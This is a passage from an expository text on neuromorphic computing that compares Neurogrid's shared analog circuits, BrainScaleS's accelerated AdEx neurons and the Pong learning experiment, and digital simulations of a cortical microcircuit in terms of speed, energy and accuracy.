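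The two arrangements affect the receiving neuron identically, so one circuit can produce the combined effect of any number of synapses that have the same time constant and reversal potential. A Neurogrid neuron therefore has separate circuits for up to four types of synapse.

The grid of transistors applies the same principle to dendrites. In the cortex, the dendritic trees of neighbouring neurons overlap, and a signal fades as it travels along a branch towards the soma. The grid reproduces this fading, much as the resistor network in Mahowald's retina averaged light over a neighbourhood. Signals from different synapses add up in the grid, so a single grid can represent all the overlapping trees on a chip. The experimenter can adjust how far a signal spreads, to match the size of the trees.

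Adding up inputs in this way does not work for somas, because they are not linear. With the equation above, two neurons that each receive a steady input of 0.3 will never fire, but a shared soma that received their combined input of 0.6 would fire repeatedly. The designers therefore gave every neuron its own soma circuit and shared the circuits for everything else.

Neurogrid's shared synapses also rule out learning at each synapse, as Indiveri and Liu (2015) point out in *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems*. To strengthen one connection and not another, a circuit must keep a separate record for each, but the shared circuit has only their sum.

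### The alternative: a circuit for every connection

In a fully dedicated architecture, every synapse, dendrite and branch of an axon has its own circuit or wire. This design is closest to the anatomy, and it would let each synapse change independently. But a million neurons with 5,000 connections each would need five billion synapse circuits. The total area of Neurogrid's 16 chips would allow about half a square micrometre per synapse, even if nothing else needed space. That is several hundred times less than the area Hynna and Boahen estimate for a simple neuron with a single synapse.

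Designers can save most of the wiring by sending addresses over a shared digital connection. But if they send a separate packet for every synapse, the traffic equals the number of connections times the average firing rate, and Benjamin et al. report that such systems had not exceeded millions of connections. Neurogrid needs far fewer packets. In their example, the memory lookup sends a spike to ten columns, the tree network copies it to six layers in each, and in five of those layers the grid passes it to a hundred neighbouring neurons. This makes 5,000 connections (10 × 5 × 100) from only ten target positions in memory.

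The 2014 paper gives the number of connections as the reason for sharing. It also argues that the cortex saves wiring in a similar way. An axon runs as a single fibre and branches only near its targets, where one end branch often makes several synapses close together. Connections within a column also follow a stereotyped plan, which a chip can store once for a whole layer.

Sharing therefore suits models of the cortex in which neighbouring neurons receive similar inputs. It would work poorly for a network in which each neuron has an arbitrary list of partners, because a packet that reaches one neuron through the grid also reaches its neighbours. The Heidelberg group's chip at the time instead gave each neuron its own synapse circuits. According to Abate, it had 512 neurons with 224 synapse circuits each.

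### Physical voltages, tabulated anatomy

Neurogrid physically emulates its somas and the spread of signals through dendrites. Each soma has its own voltage and a feedback loop like the 1991 neuron's. It is less clear whether the chip physically emulates synapses, because their total conductance is a real quantity in the circuit but no part of the chip corresponds to an individual synapse.

Even the number of connections depends on how one counts. The team reports eight billion for a test with a million neurons. In that network, half of the inhibition a neuron received came from the 8,000 nearest neurons. The figure seems to count only connections from those neurons, since a million times 8,000 is eight billion. The signal fades gradually across the grid and has no edge, so a different cut-off would give a different number of "synapses" in the same hardware.

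The long-distance wiring exists only as data. All the packets take turns on the same wires, so no wire on the board belongs to a particular axon. The memory on the attached board holds about eight million 32-bit words, or 32 megabytes. A list of five billion separate connections, with 20 bits to identify each target neuron, would need about 13 gigabytes, so the table can't list every connection. It stores the target columns, and the routing rules and the grid supply the rest.

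Unlike an anatomist's diagram, a table in a working machine does more than describe connections. Its stored bits physically determine where a packet goes, and changing them sends the spike somewhere else, as rerouting an axon would. But the bits have this effect only through a code. An engineer could give every neuron a new address and rewrite the tables to match, and the same neurons would still excite the same neighbours. The soma's voltage can't be reassigned in this way, because it has to be physically higher for more current to flow.

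This digital part delivers each spike and leaves out what happens along the axon. It doesn't calculate the voltage there in time steps, so it isn't a numerical simulation of axons in the usual sense. Neurogrid loses little by replacing axons this way if they matter to a mind only because they deliver spikes to the right places at the right times. But if the physical structure of the connections matters too, a million real voltages don't make up for its absence. The same applies to the way the brain stores memories. Indiveri and Liu stress that a biological synapse stores information and acts on the signal in the same place, whereas Neurogrid keeps its long-distance connections in a memory on one board and produces their electrical effects in circuits on another.

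### Cell types, active dendrites and attention

The million-neuron test showed that the routing worked. Benjamin et al. arranged 16 layers of inhibitory neurons in a ring, with each neuron inhibiting its own layer and the three nearest layers on either side. Although these interactions were local, the whole network synchronized at 3.7 cycles per second. Individual neurons skipped most cycles, firing only 0.42 times per second on average, but they fired in time with the rhythm.

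The team also compared single silicon neurons with recordings of four types of cortical cell: fast-spiking cells, which fire rapidly and steadily; regular-spiking cells, which slow down during a stimulus; intrinsically bursting cells, which open with a burst and continue with single spikes; and chattering cells, which produce one burst after another. The soma circuit alone could imitate the first two types, but the bursting types also needed the dendrite circuit, whose voltage-dependent channels have the S-shaped activation and bell-shaped time constant of the 2007 design. For each type, the spike times matched closely at two levels of injected current. Because the team had chosen the settings to give the best fit, the match shows that the circuit can behave like these cells, but not that it can predict their behavior.

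Dendrites in the cortex also amplify signals. NMDA receptors, channels that need both a chemical signal and a raised voltage to open, can suddenly double the response to an input once the input passes a certain strength. Neurogrid reproduced this jump, as well as the larger effect that an input to a dendrite has when it coincides with a spike travelling back from the soma.

The attention experiment used such a jump to explain an effect of attention at a much larger scale. When a macaque attends to part of a scene, neurons in the visual area V4 respond to it more strongly, and their firing rates rise by a roughly constant factor. The team modelled V4 and the frontal eye field, a region that directs attention, with populations of 128 by 128 neurons. Signals from the frontal eye field reached V4 only through NMDA receptors, which open abruptly, so one would expect attention to make firing rates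 jump rather than scale smoothly.

The average firing rate nevertheless rose smoothly with the strength of the visual input, and more steeply with attention, as in the monkeys. The reason was that the silicon neurons were not identical. Small differences in manufacture gave their ordinary excitatory synapses different strengths, with a standard deviation of 26 percent of the mean, so the neurons crossed the NMDA threshold one after another as the input grew. A population of identical neurons would have jumped together. (A later Stanford chip, Braindrop, deliberately computes with such differences.)

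Benjamin et al. present this as a new, biologically plausible mechanism. It does work despite differences between neurons, and firing rates in the cortex vary even more widely than on the chip. But the comparison with the monkeys uses the average over a patch of 361 neurons, and other mechanisms could produce the same average. The result also doesn't depend on analog hardware. Neurogrid's neurons already differed from one another, but a programmer could look for the same effect in a numerical simulation by giving each neuron a randomly chosen synaptic strength.

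## BrainScaleS: analog neurons a thousand times faster than biology

Neurogrid's silicon neurons run at the speed of the brain, but those built by a group at Heidelberg University run much faster. The group's early chip, Spikey, and the first generation of its successor, BrainScaleS, ran about 10,000 times faster than biology. The current generation runs 1,000 times faster than biology. Each neuron still has a feedback loop like the one in the 1991 circuit, but the loop now takes microseconds. Whether physical emulation counts as duplication depends partly on how much of a neuron's behaviour survives this change of speed.

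### A whole wafer of neurons

Manufacturers make many chips on one disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then usually saw them apart. For the first generation of BrainScaleS, the Heidelberg group left a 20-centimetre wafer whole and added a layer of wiring to connect its 384 chips. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, put the wafer's capacity at about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. At the usual speed-up factor of 10,000, it emulates a second of biological activity in a tenth of a millisecond. Unlike Neurogrid, the wafer has a separate circuit for every synapse. Experimenters can also join several neuron circuits to give one neuron up to 14,000 inputs.

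Schmidt and colleagues ran a model of a patch of cortex on one wafer for a year of biological time, which took 53 minutes. To fit the model on the wafer, they reduced it from about 80,000 neurons and 300 million connections to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million connections. They also ran the reduced model in NEST, a widely used simulation program, and found similar firing rates in all eight cell populations. The wafer's rates were still similar at the end of the year. But the comparison covered only firing rates, not the timing of individual spikes. Little could change the network during that year, because its synapses could not learn and a constant current replaced its input from the rest of the brain.

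Short experiments gain much less from the speed. The wafer runs ten seconds of biological time in a millisecond, but changing the inputs and weights brings the total to about ten seconds, which is no faster than the brain.

The wafer's synapses were also limited to a built-in learning rule based on the timing of spikes. Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, call this the system's main shortcoming. A processor could have computed other rules, but with the 180-nanometre manufacturing process it would have taken too much space from the neurons and synapses. The group therefore designed BrainScaleS-2 for a 65-nanometre process, which left room for two processors on each chip. The chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapse circuits each, or 131,072 synapses.

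### The equations the circuits obey

BrainScaleS neurons follow the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx, which has two coupled equations:

C dV/dt = −g(V − E) + gΔ exp((V − V_T)/Δ) − w + I

τ_w dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

The capacitance, leak and input current are the same as in the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The exponential term represents the rush of sodium at the start of a spike and is tiny when V is far below the soft threshold V_T. At V_T, a small rise in voltage increases the exponential current exactly as much as it increases the leak. Above V_T, it increases the exponential current more, so the voltage can rise faster and faster. The parameter Δ, in millivolts, sets how abruptly this happens.

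The variable w is an adaptation current that opposes the input, much like the calcium-controlled potassium current in the 1991 neuron. It follows the membrane voltage with strength a and time constant τ_w. When V reaches a second, hard threshold, the circuit sends out a spike, holds V at a reset value for the refractory period and increases w by a fixed amount b. Each spike therefore makes the next one harder to produce until w decays.

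Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, describe a circuit with a separate block for most of these terms. A single transistor operating below threshold produces the exponential term. The voltage on a second capacitor represents the adaptation variable, and an amplifier converts that voltage into a current. They adjusted 128 neurons individually, then gave them a constant input current. All 128 could produce six different firing patterns, including regular bursts and a single spike followed by silence, though the number and timing of spikes deviated slightly.

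The circuit is further from a cell's machinery than the 1991 neuron was. It has no sodium current that shuts off and no potassium current that ends the spike, because the reset replaces both. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues, 2018) notes that the design also uses the fast behaviour of transistors above threshold. Mead's parallel between transistors and ion channels applies only below threshold, so it can't justify most of this circuit. Like a neuron, the circuit has a real voltage on a real capacitor, and that voltage obeys equations of the same form.

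Using the chip differs in practice from running a program, whether or not Pehle and colleagues are right that "no differential equation gets solved" on it. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) compares using it to doing an experiment in a physics laboratory, because nobody can pause the circuits or repeat a run exactly. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel gave one neuron the same input several times without changing its settings. The spikes lined up well at first, but their times drifted apart as each trial went on. A program given the same starting values and random numbers can repeat a run exactly.

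A computer with too little hardware to simulate a large network all at once can process the neurons one after another and take longer. An analog neuron needs dedicated circuitry throughout the run, so the number of circuits limits the size of the network, as Heinemann and Schemmel (2026) explain in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*. But any network that fits on the hardware runs at the same speed, whatever its size.

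### Why the voltage curve keeps its shape

Uniform rescaling explains how a circuit can obey a neuron's equations and still run a thousand times faster. Let t be the time on a laboratory clock and s the biological time that the chip has covered. If the speed-up factor is k, then s = kt. Suppose that V(s) is the voltage of a biological neuron that follows the AdEx equations. The chip should trace the same curve in less time, so its voltage U has to satisfy

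U(t) = V(kt)

By the chain rule, dU/dt = k dV/ds, which means that the chip's voltage changes k times as fast. Dividing the neuron's membrane equation by g, and writing τ for the time constant C/g, gives

τ dV/ds = −(V − E) + Δ exp((V − V_T)/Δ) + (I − w)/g

Replacing dV/ds with (1/k) dU/dt, and V with U, turns this into

(τ/k) dU/dt = −(U − E) + Δ exp((U − V_T)/Δ) + (I − w)/g

where I and w now take their values at biological time kt. This is the original equation with τ/k in place of τ. The same substitution turns τ_w into τ_w/k in the adaptation equation, and it shortens the decay of synaptic currents in the same way. None of the voltages in the equations has changed. If the chip starts from the same state as the neuron and receives the same input compressed by a factor of k, it goes through the same voltages in the same order.

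Spikes also involve durations that appear in neither equation. A neuron that crosses its threshold at biological time s₁ can fire again at s₁ + r, where r is the refractory period. On the chip, these times are s₁/k and (s₁ + r)/k, so the refractory period must last r/k. Likewise, a spike that takes a time d to reach another neuron must take d/k on the chip. The jump b in the adaptation current has no duration, so it stays the same. If a designer divides every time constant, delay and refractory period by k, spikes across the network keep their order and the ratios between their intervals.

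The example neuron, with a capacitance of 200 picofarads (pF) and a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens (nS), has a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A circuit with 2 pF and 100 nS has a time constant of 20 microseconds, so k is 1,000. (Compared with a cell whose time constant is 10 milliseconds, k would be 500.) The circuit's leak conductance is ten times the neuron's, so it needs ten times the input current to produce the same voltages. Instead of 200 picoamps for 10 milliseconds, it needs 2 nanoamps for 10 microseconds. Its voltage then peaks 7.87 millivolts above rest, as the neuron's does, although the pulse delivers only a hundredth of the charge.

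These values are close to those of the real chip. Billaudelle and colleagues report a membrane capacitance of up to 2.47 pF and time constants from 0.6 to 915 microseconds, which correspond to 0.6 to 915 milliseconds in a cell. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (Schemmel, Kriener and colleagues, 2017) describes the same scaling for synapses, whose currents typically decay with a time constant of 2 microseconds.

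Running faster also saves chip area, because a fast neuron can have a small capacitor without needing a tiny leak conductance. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) says that acceleration increases both the speed of the circuits and the number that fit on the silicon.

### What resists rescaling

The derivation requires every duration to shrink by the same factor, but designers can't choose all of them freely. A neuron that fires at 10 hertz in the brain fires at 10 kilohertz on BrainScaleS-2, so 512 such neurons send out about five million spikes per second. A first-generation wafer runs 10,000 times faster than biology, so 200,000 of these neurons would send out 20 billion spikes per second. The wafer's internal wiring can carry heavy spike traffic, but its connections to the outside can't. When average firing rates exceeded the biological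 equivalent of 30 hertz, Schmidt and colleagues recorded spikes from only 30 neurons.

Signals also take time to travel between chips, and speeding up the neurons does not shorten this delay. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) describe a case that will hold up to 24 chips, with programmable digital chips passing spikes between them. In a four-chip prototype, a spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to go from one chip to another. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, that is equivalent to about one millisecond in the brain, roughly a tenth of a typical membrane time constant. At 10,000, it would be about ten milliseconds, as long as the time constant. An experimenter can lower the speed-up factor if the delay distorts a model, but only within the range the circuits allow.

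Ilmberger and Schemmel expect the design to extend to at least 120 chips, with about 61,000 neurons and an extra delay of 0.4 microseconds. One first-generation wafer has more than three times as many neurons. The digital chips use more than ten times as much power as the neuromorphic chips they connect.

Heinemann and Schemmel propose replacing them with small routing chips placed next to the neuromorphic ones. In their computer simulations, a spike took at least 16 nanoseconds to pass from one routing chip to the next, equivalent to 16 microseconds in the brain. The simulated router sent every spike everywhere, and they expect one that selects destinations to be slower.

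If a transmission error corrupts a chip's settings, the sender transmits them again, but it never resends a spike. A spike's arrival time is the only record of when it happened, so a resent spike would be recorded at the wrong time. Heinemann and Schemmel accept losing a few spikes on the grounds that synapses in the brain are unreliable too.

A fast network also needs a fast environment. A robot arm that takes a tenth of a second to respond would take the equivalent of 100 seconds on the network's timescale. Pehle and colleagues describe a robot built to avoid this delay, with light sensors that move over an illuminated surface. It uses the type of actuator that positions the heads in a hard drive, which can react to pulses of about 10 microseconds. A small network on the chip guided the sensors towards the brightest spot. Pehle and colleagues concede that the robot has little practical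 use.

It is usually easier to simulate the environment. In another experiment, the analog neurons emulated a simplified circuit from a bee's brain, while the chip's processors calculated the bee's position and what it sensed. The bee wandered away from its nest, flew back and then circled close to it, all in 200 milliseconds, which represented 200 seconds of biological time. To improve the circling, the experimenters let the network's weights evolve over 200 generations of 1,000 bees. This took about 12 hours and would have taken 448 days at biological speed. Baumbach, Billaudelle and colleagues report that an emulated insect completed 5.5 biological hours of exploration in 20 seconds. In these experiments, the neurons had real voltages, but the insect's body and surroundings were simulated numerically.

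### A prototype learns Pong

Wunderlich and colleagues used a similar arrangement to test whether an early BrainScaleS-2 chip could learn. The chip had only 32 neurons and 1,024 synapses, and the neurons followed the leaky integrate-and-fire model instead of AdEx. The task was a simplified version of the video game Pong. The ball bounced off three walls, and the network had to keep a paddle under it on the open fourth side.

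The experimenters divided the field into 32 columns, each with one input and one neuron. In every round, the input for the ball's current column sent 20 spikes, 10 microseconds apart, to all the neurons. The paddle then moved towards the column of the neuron that fired most often. The reward was 1 if this was the ball's column, 0.7 if it was one column off, 0.4 for two columns, 0.1 for three and 0 for anything further away.

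The chip's processor then changed the weight w of each synapse by

Δw = β(R − R̄)A

Here β is the learning rate, R is the reward and R̄ is the average reward recently received for that ball position. A measures how closely the neuron's spikes followed the input spikes at that synapse. Suppose R̄ is 0.4 and the network picks the column next to the ball. The reward of 0.7 is 0.3 above average, so synapses whose input was followed by output spikes grow stronger. If the network picks a column far from the ball, R − R̄ is −0.4 and the same synapses become weaker.

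After 50,000 rounds, the network aimed the paddle well enough to catch the ball from about 93 percent of the columns. For comparison, Wunderlich and colleagues simulated the network in NEST on one core of a desktop processor.

| | Chip | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Network activity in one round (200 biological milliseconds) | 0.22 ms | 1.2 ms, or 4.3 ms with added noise |
| Whole round, including learning | 0.4 ms | About 50 ms |
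| 50,000 rounds | 25 seconds | 40 minutes |
| Energy for one round | 23 microjoules | At least 29 millijoules, or 106 with added noise |

The chip finished about a hundred times sooner than the software, but the software spent most of its time on a learning-rule script that Wunderlich and colleagues had not optimised for speed. For the network alone, the chip was about 5 times faster than the simulation without noise and 20 times faster than the one with noise. The chip also used less than a thousandth of the energy. That comparison favours the software in one respect, because the software's figure covers only the network while the chip's also includes the learning rule and the game, but the chip's figure leaves out its supporting board.

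The software could not learn without noise. A noiseless network responds to a given ball position in nearly the same way every time, so it rarely tries a different column to see whether that would earn more. On the chip, small fluctuations in the circuits already provided this variation by changing the number of spikes from one round to the next. Calculated noise served the same purpose. When Wunderlich and colleagues added a random current to each simulated neuron, the software learned in fewer rounds than the chip and played better in the end. The simulated neurons also lacked the slight differences found among the neurons on the chip.

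### Where the chip still calculates

The Pong experiment combined physical emulation and calculation on a single chip. A spike reaches a BrainScaleS-2 synapse as a six-bit address. If this address matches the one stored there, the synapse reads its weight, a whole number from 0 to 63, and converts it into a current pulse that lasts about 4 nanoseconds and has a height proportional to the weight. The rest of the process is analog. Charge collects on a wire, leaks away within microseconds and drives a current into the neuron's membrane.

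Learning on the chip combines analog measurement with digital calculation, an approach Pehle and colleagues call hybrid plasticity. When a neuron fires, a sensor circuit in each of its synapses adds to a stored voltage, adding more if an input spike has only just arrived. A converter turns the voltage into an eight-bit number. The processor combines this number with others, such as the reward, and writes a new weight into the synapse's memory. Experimenters can change the learning rule by rewriting a program, which they could not do on the first-generation wafer.

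In the Pong experiment, the processor also updated the average reward after every round:

new R̄ = R̄ + γ(R − R̄)

where γ is a small fixed number. This is a step of the forward Euler method, applied to an equation of the same form as that of a passive membrane:

τ dR̄/dt = −(R̄ − R)

with γ equal to the length of the step divided by τ. The chip therefore reproduced two processes of the same mathematical type in different ways. The membrane voltage returned to rest because charge leaked off a capacitor, whereas the average reward moved towards recent rewards because a processor subtracted, multiplied and added.

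The claim that the chip solves no differential equations therefore holds for its neurons and synaptic currents, but not for everything that can shape their behaviour. Wunderlich and colleagues note that in the brain, neurons that release dopamine signal the difference between actual and expected reward, and dopamine influences how synapses change. The chip calculates that difference by subtraction, so BrainScaleS-2 emulates the neurons but only simulates the reward signal that guides their learning. This matters if a duplicate of a mind would need to learn from reward.

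## A patch of cortex computed step by step on digital machines

BrainScaleS-2 uses calculation to support a network of analog neurons, whereas a fully digital machine calculates the neurons too. The standard test for fully digital machines is a model of the cortical tissue under one square millimetre of surface, which the neuroscientists Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* gives the model's size as 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. The network that Schmidt and colleagues ran on an analog wafer was a version of this model with a tenth as many neurons.

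The full model has four layers, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Excitatory spikes push other neurons towards their threshold, and inhibitory spikes push them away from it. Potjans and Diesmann took the probability of a connection between any two populations from anatomical and physiological studies, and otherwise wired the neurons at random. Each neuron receives 3,880 synapses on average. Earlier models had fewer connections than real cortex, and it was unclear how this affected their activity. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) credit the full-density model with removing this uncertainty. It reproduces the irregular, unsynchronised firing of cortex at plausible rates, about three spikes per second on average. But its neurons are simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, so it explains only basic features of cortical activity.

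*PyGeNN* lists the settings. Each neuron rests at −65 mV, fires at −50 mV and has a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds. A typical excitatory spike starts a current of about 88 picoamps that decays with a time constant of 0.5 milliseconds. With a membrane resistance of 40 megohms, this current raises the voltage by at most 0.15 mV, so a resting neuron needs about a hundred such spikes to arrive at nearly the same time before it fires. Inhibitory spikes are four times as strong.

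### One step of a tenth of a millisecond

NEST, the simulation program that several of the analog teams used for comparison, stores a few numbers for each neuron: its voltage, its synaptic current and a countdown for the refractory period. For each synapse it stores a target, a weight and a delay. It then advances the whole network in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

The forward Euler method would introduce an error at every step, but NEST can avoid that error here. Between spikes, the equations of these neurons are linear and have an exact solution. Over 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage's distance from rest shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.1/10), or 0.990, and the synaptic current shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.1/0.5), or 0.819. If v is the voltage above rest in millivolts and i is the synaptic current in picoamps, one step without external input is

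new v = 0.990 v + 0.00036 i

new i = 0.819 i + weights of the spikes that arrive

A neuron that is 10 mV above rest and has a synaptic current of 88 picoamps therefore moves to 9.93 mV. The factors are the same at every step, so the program needs to calculate them only once. If v reaches 15, the program records a spike, sets v to zero and holds it there for 20 steps.

Next, the program delivers the spike. Suppose a neuron fires at step 1,000 and one of its synapses has a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, or 15 steps. The program adds that synapse's weight to a memory slot that the target neuron will read at step 1,015. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) give each neuron a ring of 60 slots. Step 1,015 uses slot 55, which the program reuses after 6 milliseconds of biological time.

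About 25 neurons fire in an average step, and each has thousands of targets, so the program delivers about 96,000 spikes per step. The targets' data are scattered through memory, and an ordinary processor spends much of its time waiting for that data. Computing the voltages is a small part of the work.

No delay in the model is shorter than 0.1 milliseconds, so neurons can't affect one another within a step. A processor core can update them one after another, in any order, without changing the result. On a conventional computer with 128 cores, each core updates several hundred neurons this way, even those that would be active simultaneously in the cortex.

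### From minutes to a twentieth of a second

When the model first appeared, computers took several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. Groups with very different machines then competed to run it faster. Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023 in a review, and the last two rows of the table come from later work.

| Year | Machine | Time to compute one biological second | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
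|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 supercomputer nodes running NEST | 2.5 s | 9,941 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 s | 4,400 |
| 2018 | One graphics processor | 1.8 s | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 s | 601 |
| 2021 | One graphics processor | 0.7 s | No figure |
| 2021 | Two conventional nodes running NEST | 0.53 s | 480 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 programmable chips | 0.25 s | 284 |
| 2023 | One graphics processor | 0.27 s | 74 |
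| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 programmable chips | 0.05 s | 48 |
| 2024 | One programmable chip | 0.79 s | 21 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 0.044 s | 13 |

SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine made of many small digital processors. Its designers built it to run networks at the speed of the brain in steps of 1 millisecond, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds for accurate spike times. In 2018 its operators had to slow the simulation down 20-fold. A year later, another team divided the processing of incoming spikes among more cores. The team also changed the starting voltages, because too many neurons had been firing in the first step. As Senk and colleagues recount, SpiNNaker then computed each 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds for 12 hours.

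Conventional computers soon ran the simulation faster than real time as well. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, did so on a single node, and adding a second node made the simulation faster still. They wanted the extra speed to study learning and development, which take hours or days in a brain.

Further gains depend mostly on moving data faster. At 100 times biological speed, which many modellers aim for, a step lasts one microsecond. A message between two supercomputer nodes takes 0.5 to 5 microseconds. Graphics processors have a similar problem. The GeNN simulator launches four small programs at every step, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the launches alone take at least 10 microseconds and limit the simulation to about ten times biological speed.

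The neuroAIx team got past this limit with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose digital circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. They added custom links between distant chips and a routing method designed for those links. Schöfmann and colleagues used four commercial processors that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Together, these have 5,888 cores, each with its own fast memory and only about 13 neurons to update. A core stores the synapses from one group of neurons to another, so it can look up the targets of an incoming spike in its own memory.

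With this arrangement, a step takes about 4.4 microseconds, and the model runs 22.7 times faster than biology, which Schöfmann and colleagues present as a record. When they doubled the number of processors to eight, the speed dropped to 15.6 times that of biology, because this network gains more from keeping its data close together than from extra processors. The timing excludes preparation. Simulating fifteen minutes of cortical activity takes about 40 seconds, but building the table that routes the spikes takes 130 seconds.

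Acceleration therefore does not distinguish analog hardware from digital. BrainScaleS-1 still has a far higher speed-up factor, at 10,000, but only for a network small enough to fit on the wafer. Comparing synaptic events per second, where an event is one spike arriving at one synapse, accounts for the difference in network size. Schmidt and colleagues report 162 billion per second on the wafer, and the Graphcore result works out at about 22 billion. The newer BrainScaleS-2 would need more than 2,000 chips to hold the full model.

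The energy figures are even closer. The wafer uses less than 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, against 13 for the Graphcore processors. This comparison favors the digital machine, because the wafer's figure is based on the worst-case power of its entire system, while the Graphcore figure covers only the processors, and because the wafer is made with a manufacturing process from 1999. Both need at least ten thousand times as much energy as the brain, which uses an estimated 19 to 760 millionths of a nanojoule per event.

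### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

Other groups have used digital machines to make simulations larger rather than faster. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two simulations on a human scale. In one, Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons. The simulation ran on 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer, 578 times slower than a biological cerebellum. They tested it on a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. Its output cells fired at between 50 and 80 hertz, within the range physiologists have measured in animals.

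Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, about the number in a human brain, with 47.8 trillion synapses. They used 14,012 graphics processors, and the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired.

No map of a human brain's individual connections exists, so Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide. They then adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals resembled a person's. The simulated and measured signals correlated at 0.75 across the cortex. This gives little information about single neurons, since each cube contains a great many of them. The model also has fewer than a third as many synapses as anatomists estimate for the human neocortex alone. Zanichelli and colleagues class simulations of this kind as feasibility studies.

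Memory and the links between chips now limit such simulations more than processing power does. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times its memory.

### Errors of the step and errors of the circuit

Even with exact integration, a simulation of the microcircuit contains errors. The computer rounds its numbers, records a spike at the end of a step even if the voltage crossed the threshold in the middle, and can only use delays that are whole numbers of steps. Programmers can reduce the timing errors by shortening the step. They can also check for them by comparing the results with those from a version of NEST that calculates spike times between steps, as the 2018 comparison of NEST and SpiNNaker did. The AdEx neurons of BrainScaleS are harder to simulate accurately because they have no exact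 solution of this kind, so a program has to approximate their voltages as well as their spike times.

A digital machine such as neuroAIx can reproduce its own simulation bit for bit, but its spikes do not match those of NEST one for one, even when both use the same connections. A rounding difference can shift a spike by one time step, and that spike then reaches thousands of other neurons. Modellers therefore judge a run by its statistics. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating 15 minutes of biological time and comparing three distributions with reference data: firing rates, the irregularity of the intervals between each neuron's spikes, and the correlations between neurons' spike counts.

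These tests are less demanding than they sound. If a modeller replaces all the weights between two populations with their average, the correlation measures stay the same. A mathematical theory that treats each population as a whole can predict the averages and correlations of population activity without simulating individual neurons. Only direct simulation has so far produced the full distributions, but close agreement in the main statistics can't show that two systems work the same way inside.

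An analog run has no time step, so its errors come from the circuits. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023), which describes how the Heidelberg group put the wafer into operation, treats variation between circuits and some faulty components as unavoidable. Müller and colleagues explain that calibration can reduce the deviations. Even then, repeating a run will not give exactly the same result.

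Schmidt and colleagues' comparison of the wafer with NEST shows how these errors affect a network. They first had to change the model. They cut the average number of synapses per neuron from 3,880 to about 308 and strengthened the remaining ones to compensate. Some of the loss was unplanned, because the wafer had no room to route every connection. The synapses now changed a conductance instead of delivering a fixed current, and their currents decayed more slowly than in the original model.

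Schmidt and colleagues then made the same changes to the NEST version and randomly varied its neurons' settings, with a spread estimated from the wafer's calibration. The comparison therefore tests whether software can predict the wafer's behavior when it accounts for the wafer's peculiarities, not whether the wafer reproduces the original model. They judged the firing rates comparable from plots of nine seconds of biological time and gave no figure for the difference. Correlations between neurons would have been a harder test, since cutting the number of connections can change them even when the firing rates stay the same.

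A second network in the same study behaved differently on the wafer and in NEST at high firing rates. It had 2,083 neurons in one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and the experimenters varied the strength of the inhibition and the rate of the external input. The wafer and NEST produced similar firing patterns until the average rate exceeded roughly 30 to 50 hertz. Above that, the wafer's synaptic input circuits saturated, so further spikes had less effect than the equations specified. The NEST model did not include this saturation. Few cortical networks fire that fast on average, but the result shows that a circuit can deviate from its intended equations in ways that calibration does not remove.

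How accurately a system reproduces a neuron is a separate question from whether it does so numerically or physically. For a neuron that should be 10 mV above rest, NEST stores the number 10 to about sixteen digits. More digits would make the value more accurate but would not produce a membrane voltage. A badly calibrated analog circuit might be at the equivalent of 11 mV, but its voltage would still drive a real current through its leak.

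## Electronic neurons matched to living cells or connected to them

With an amplifier and an electrode, a silicon neuron could drive current through a living cell as well as through its own leak. Medical researchers would like to build implants that do this. For example, some brainstem neurons link heart rhythm to breathing rhythm, and age or disease can break the link. An electronic substitute would have to respond to each input much as the lost cell did, so matching the cell's average firing rate would not be enough.

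### Fitting a circuit to one cell

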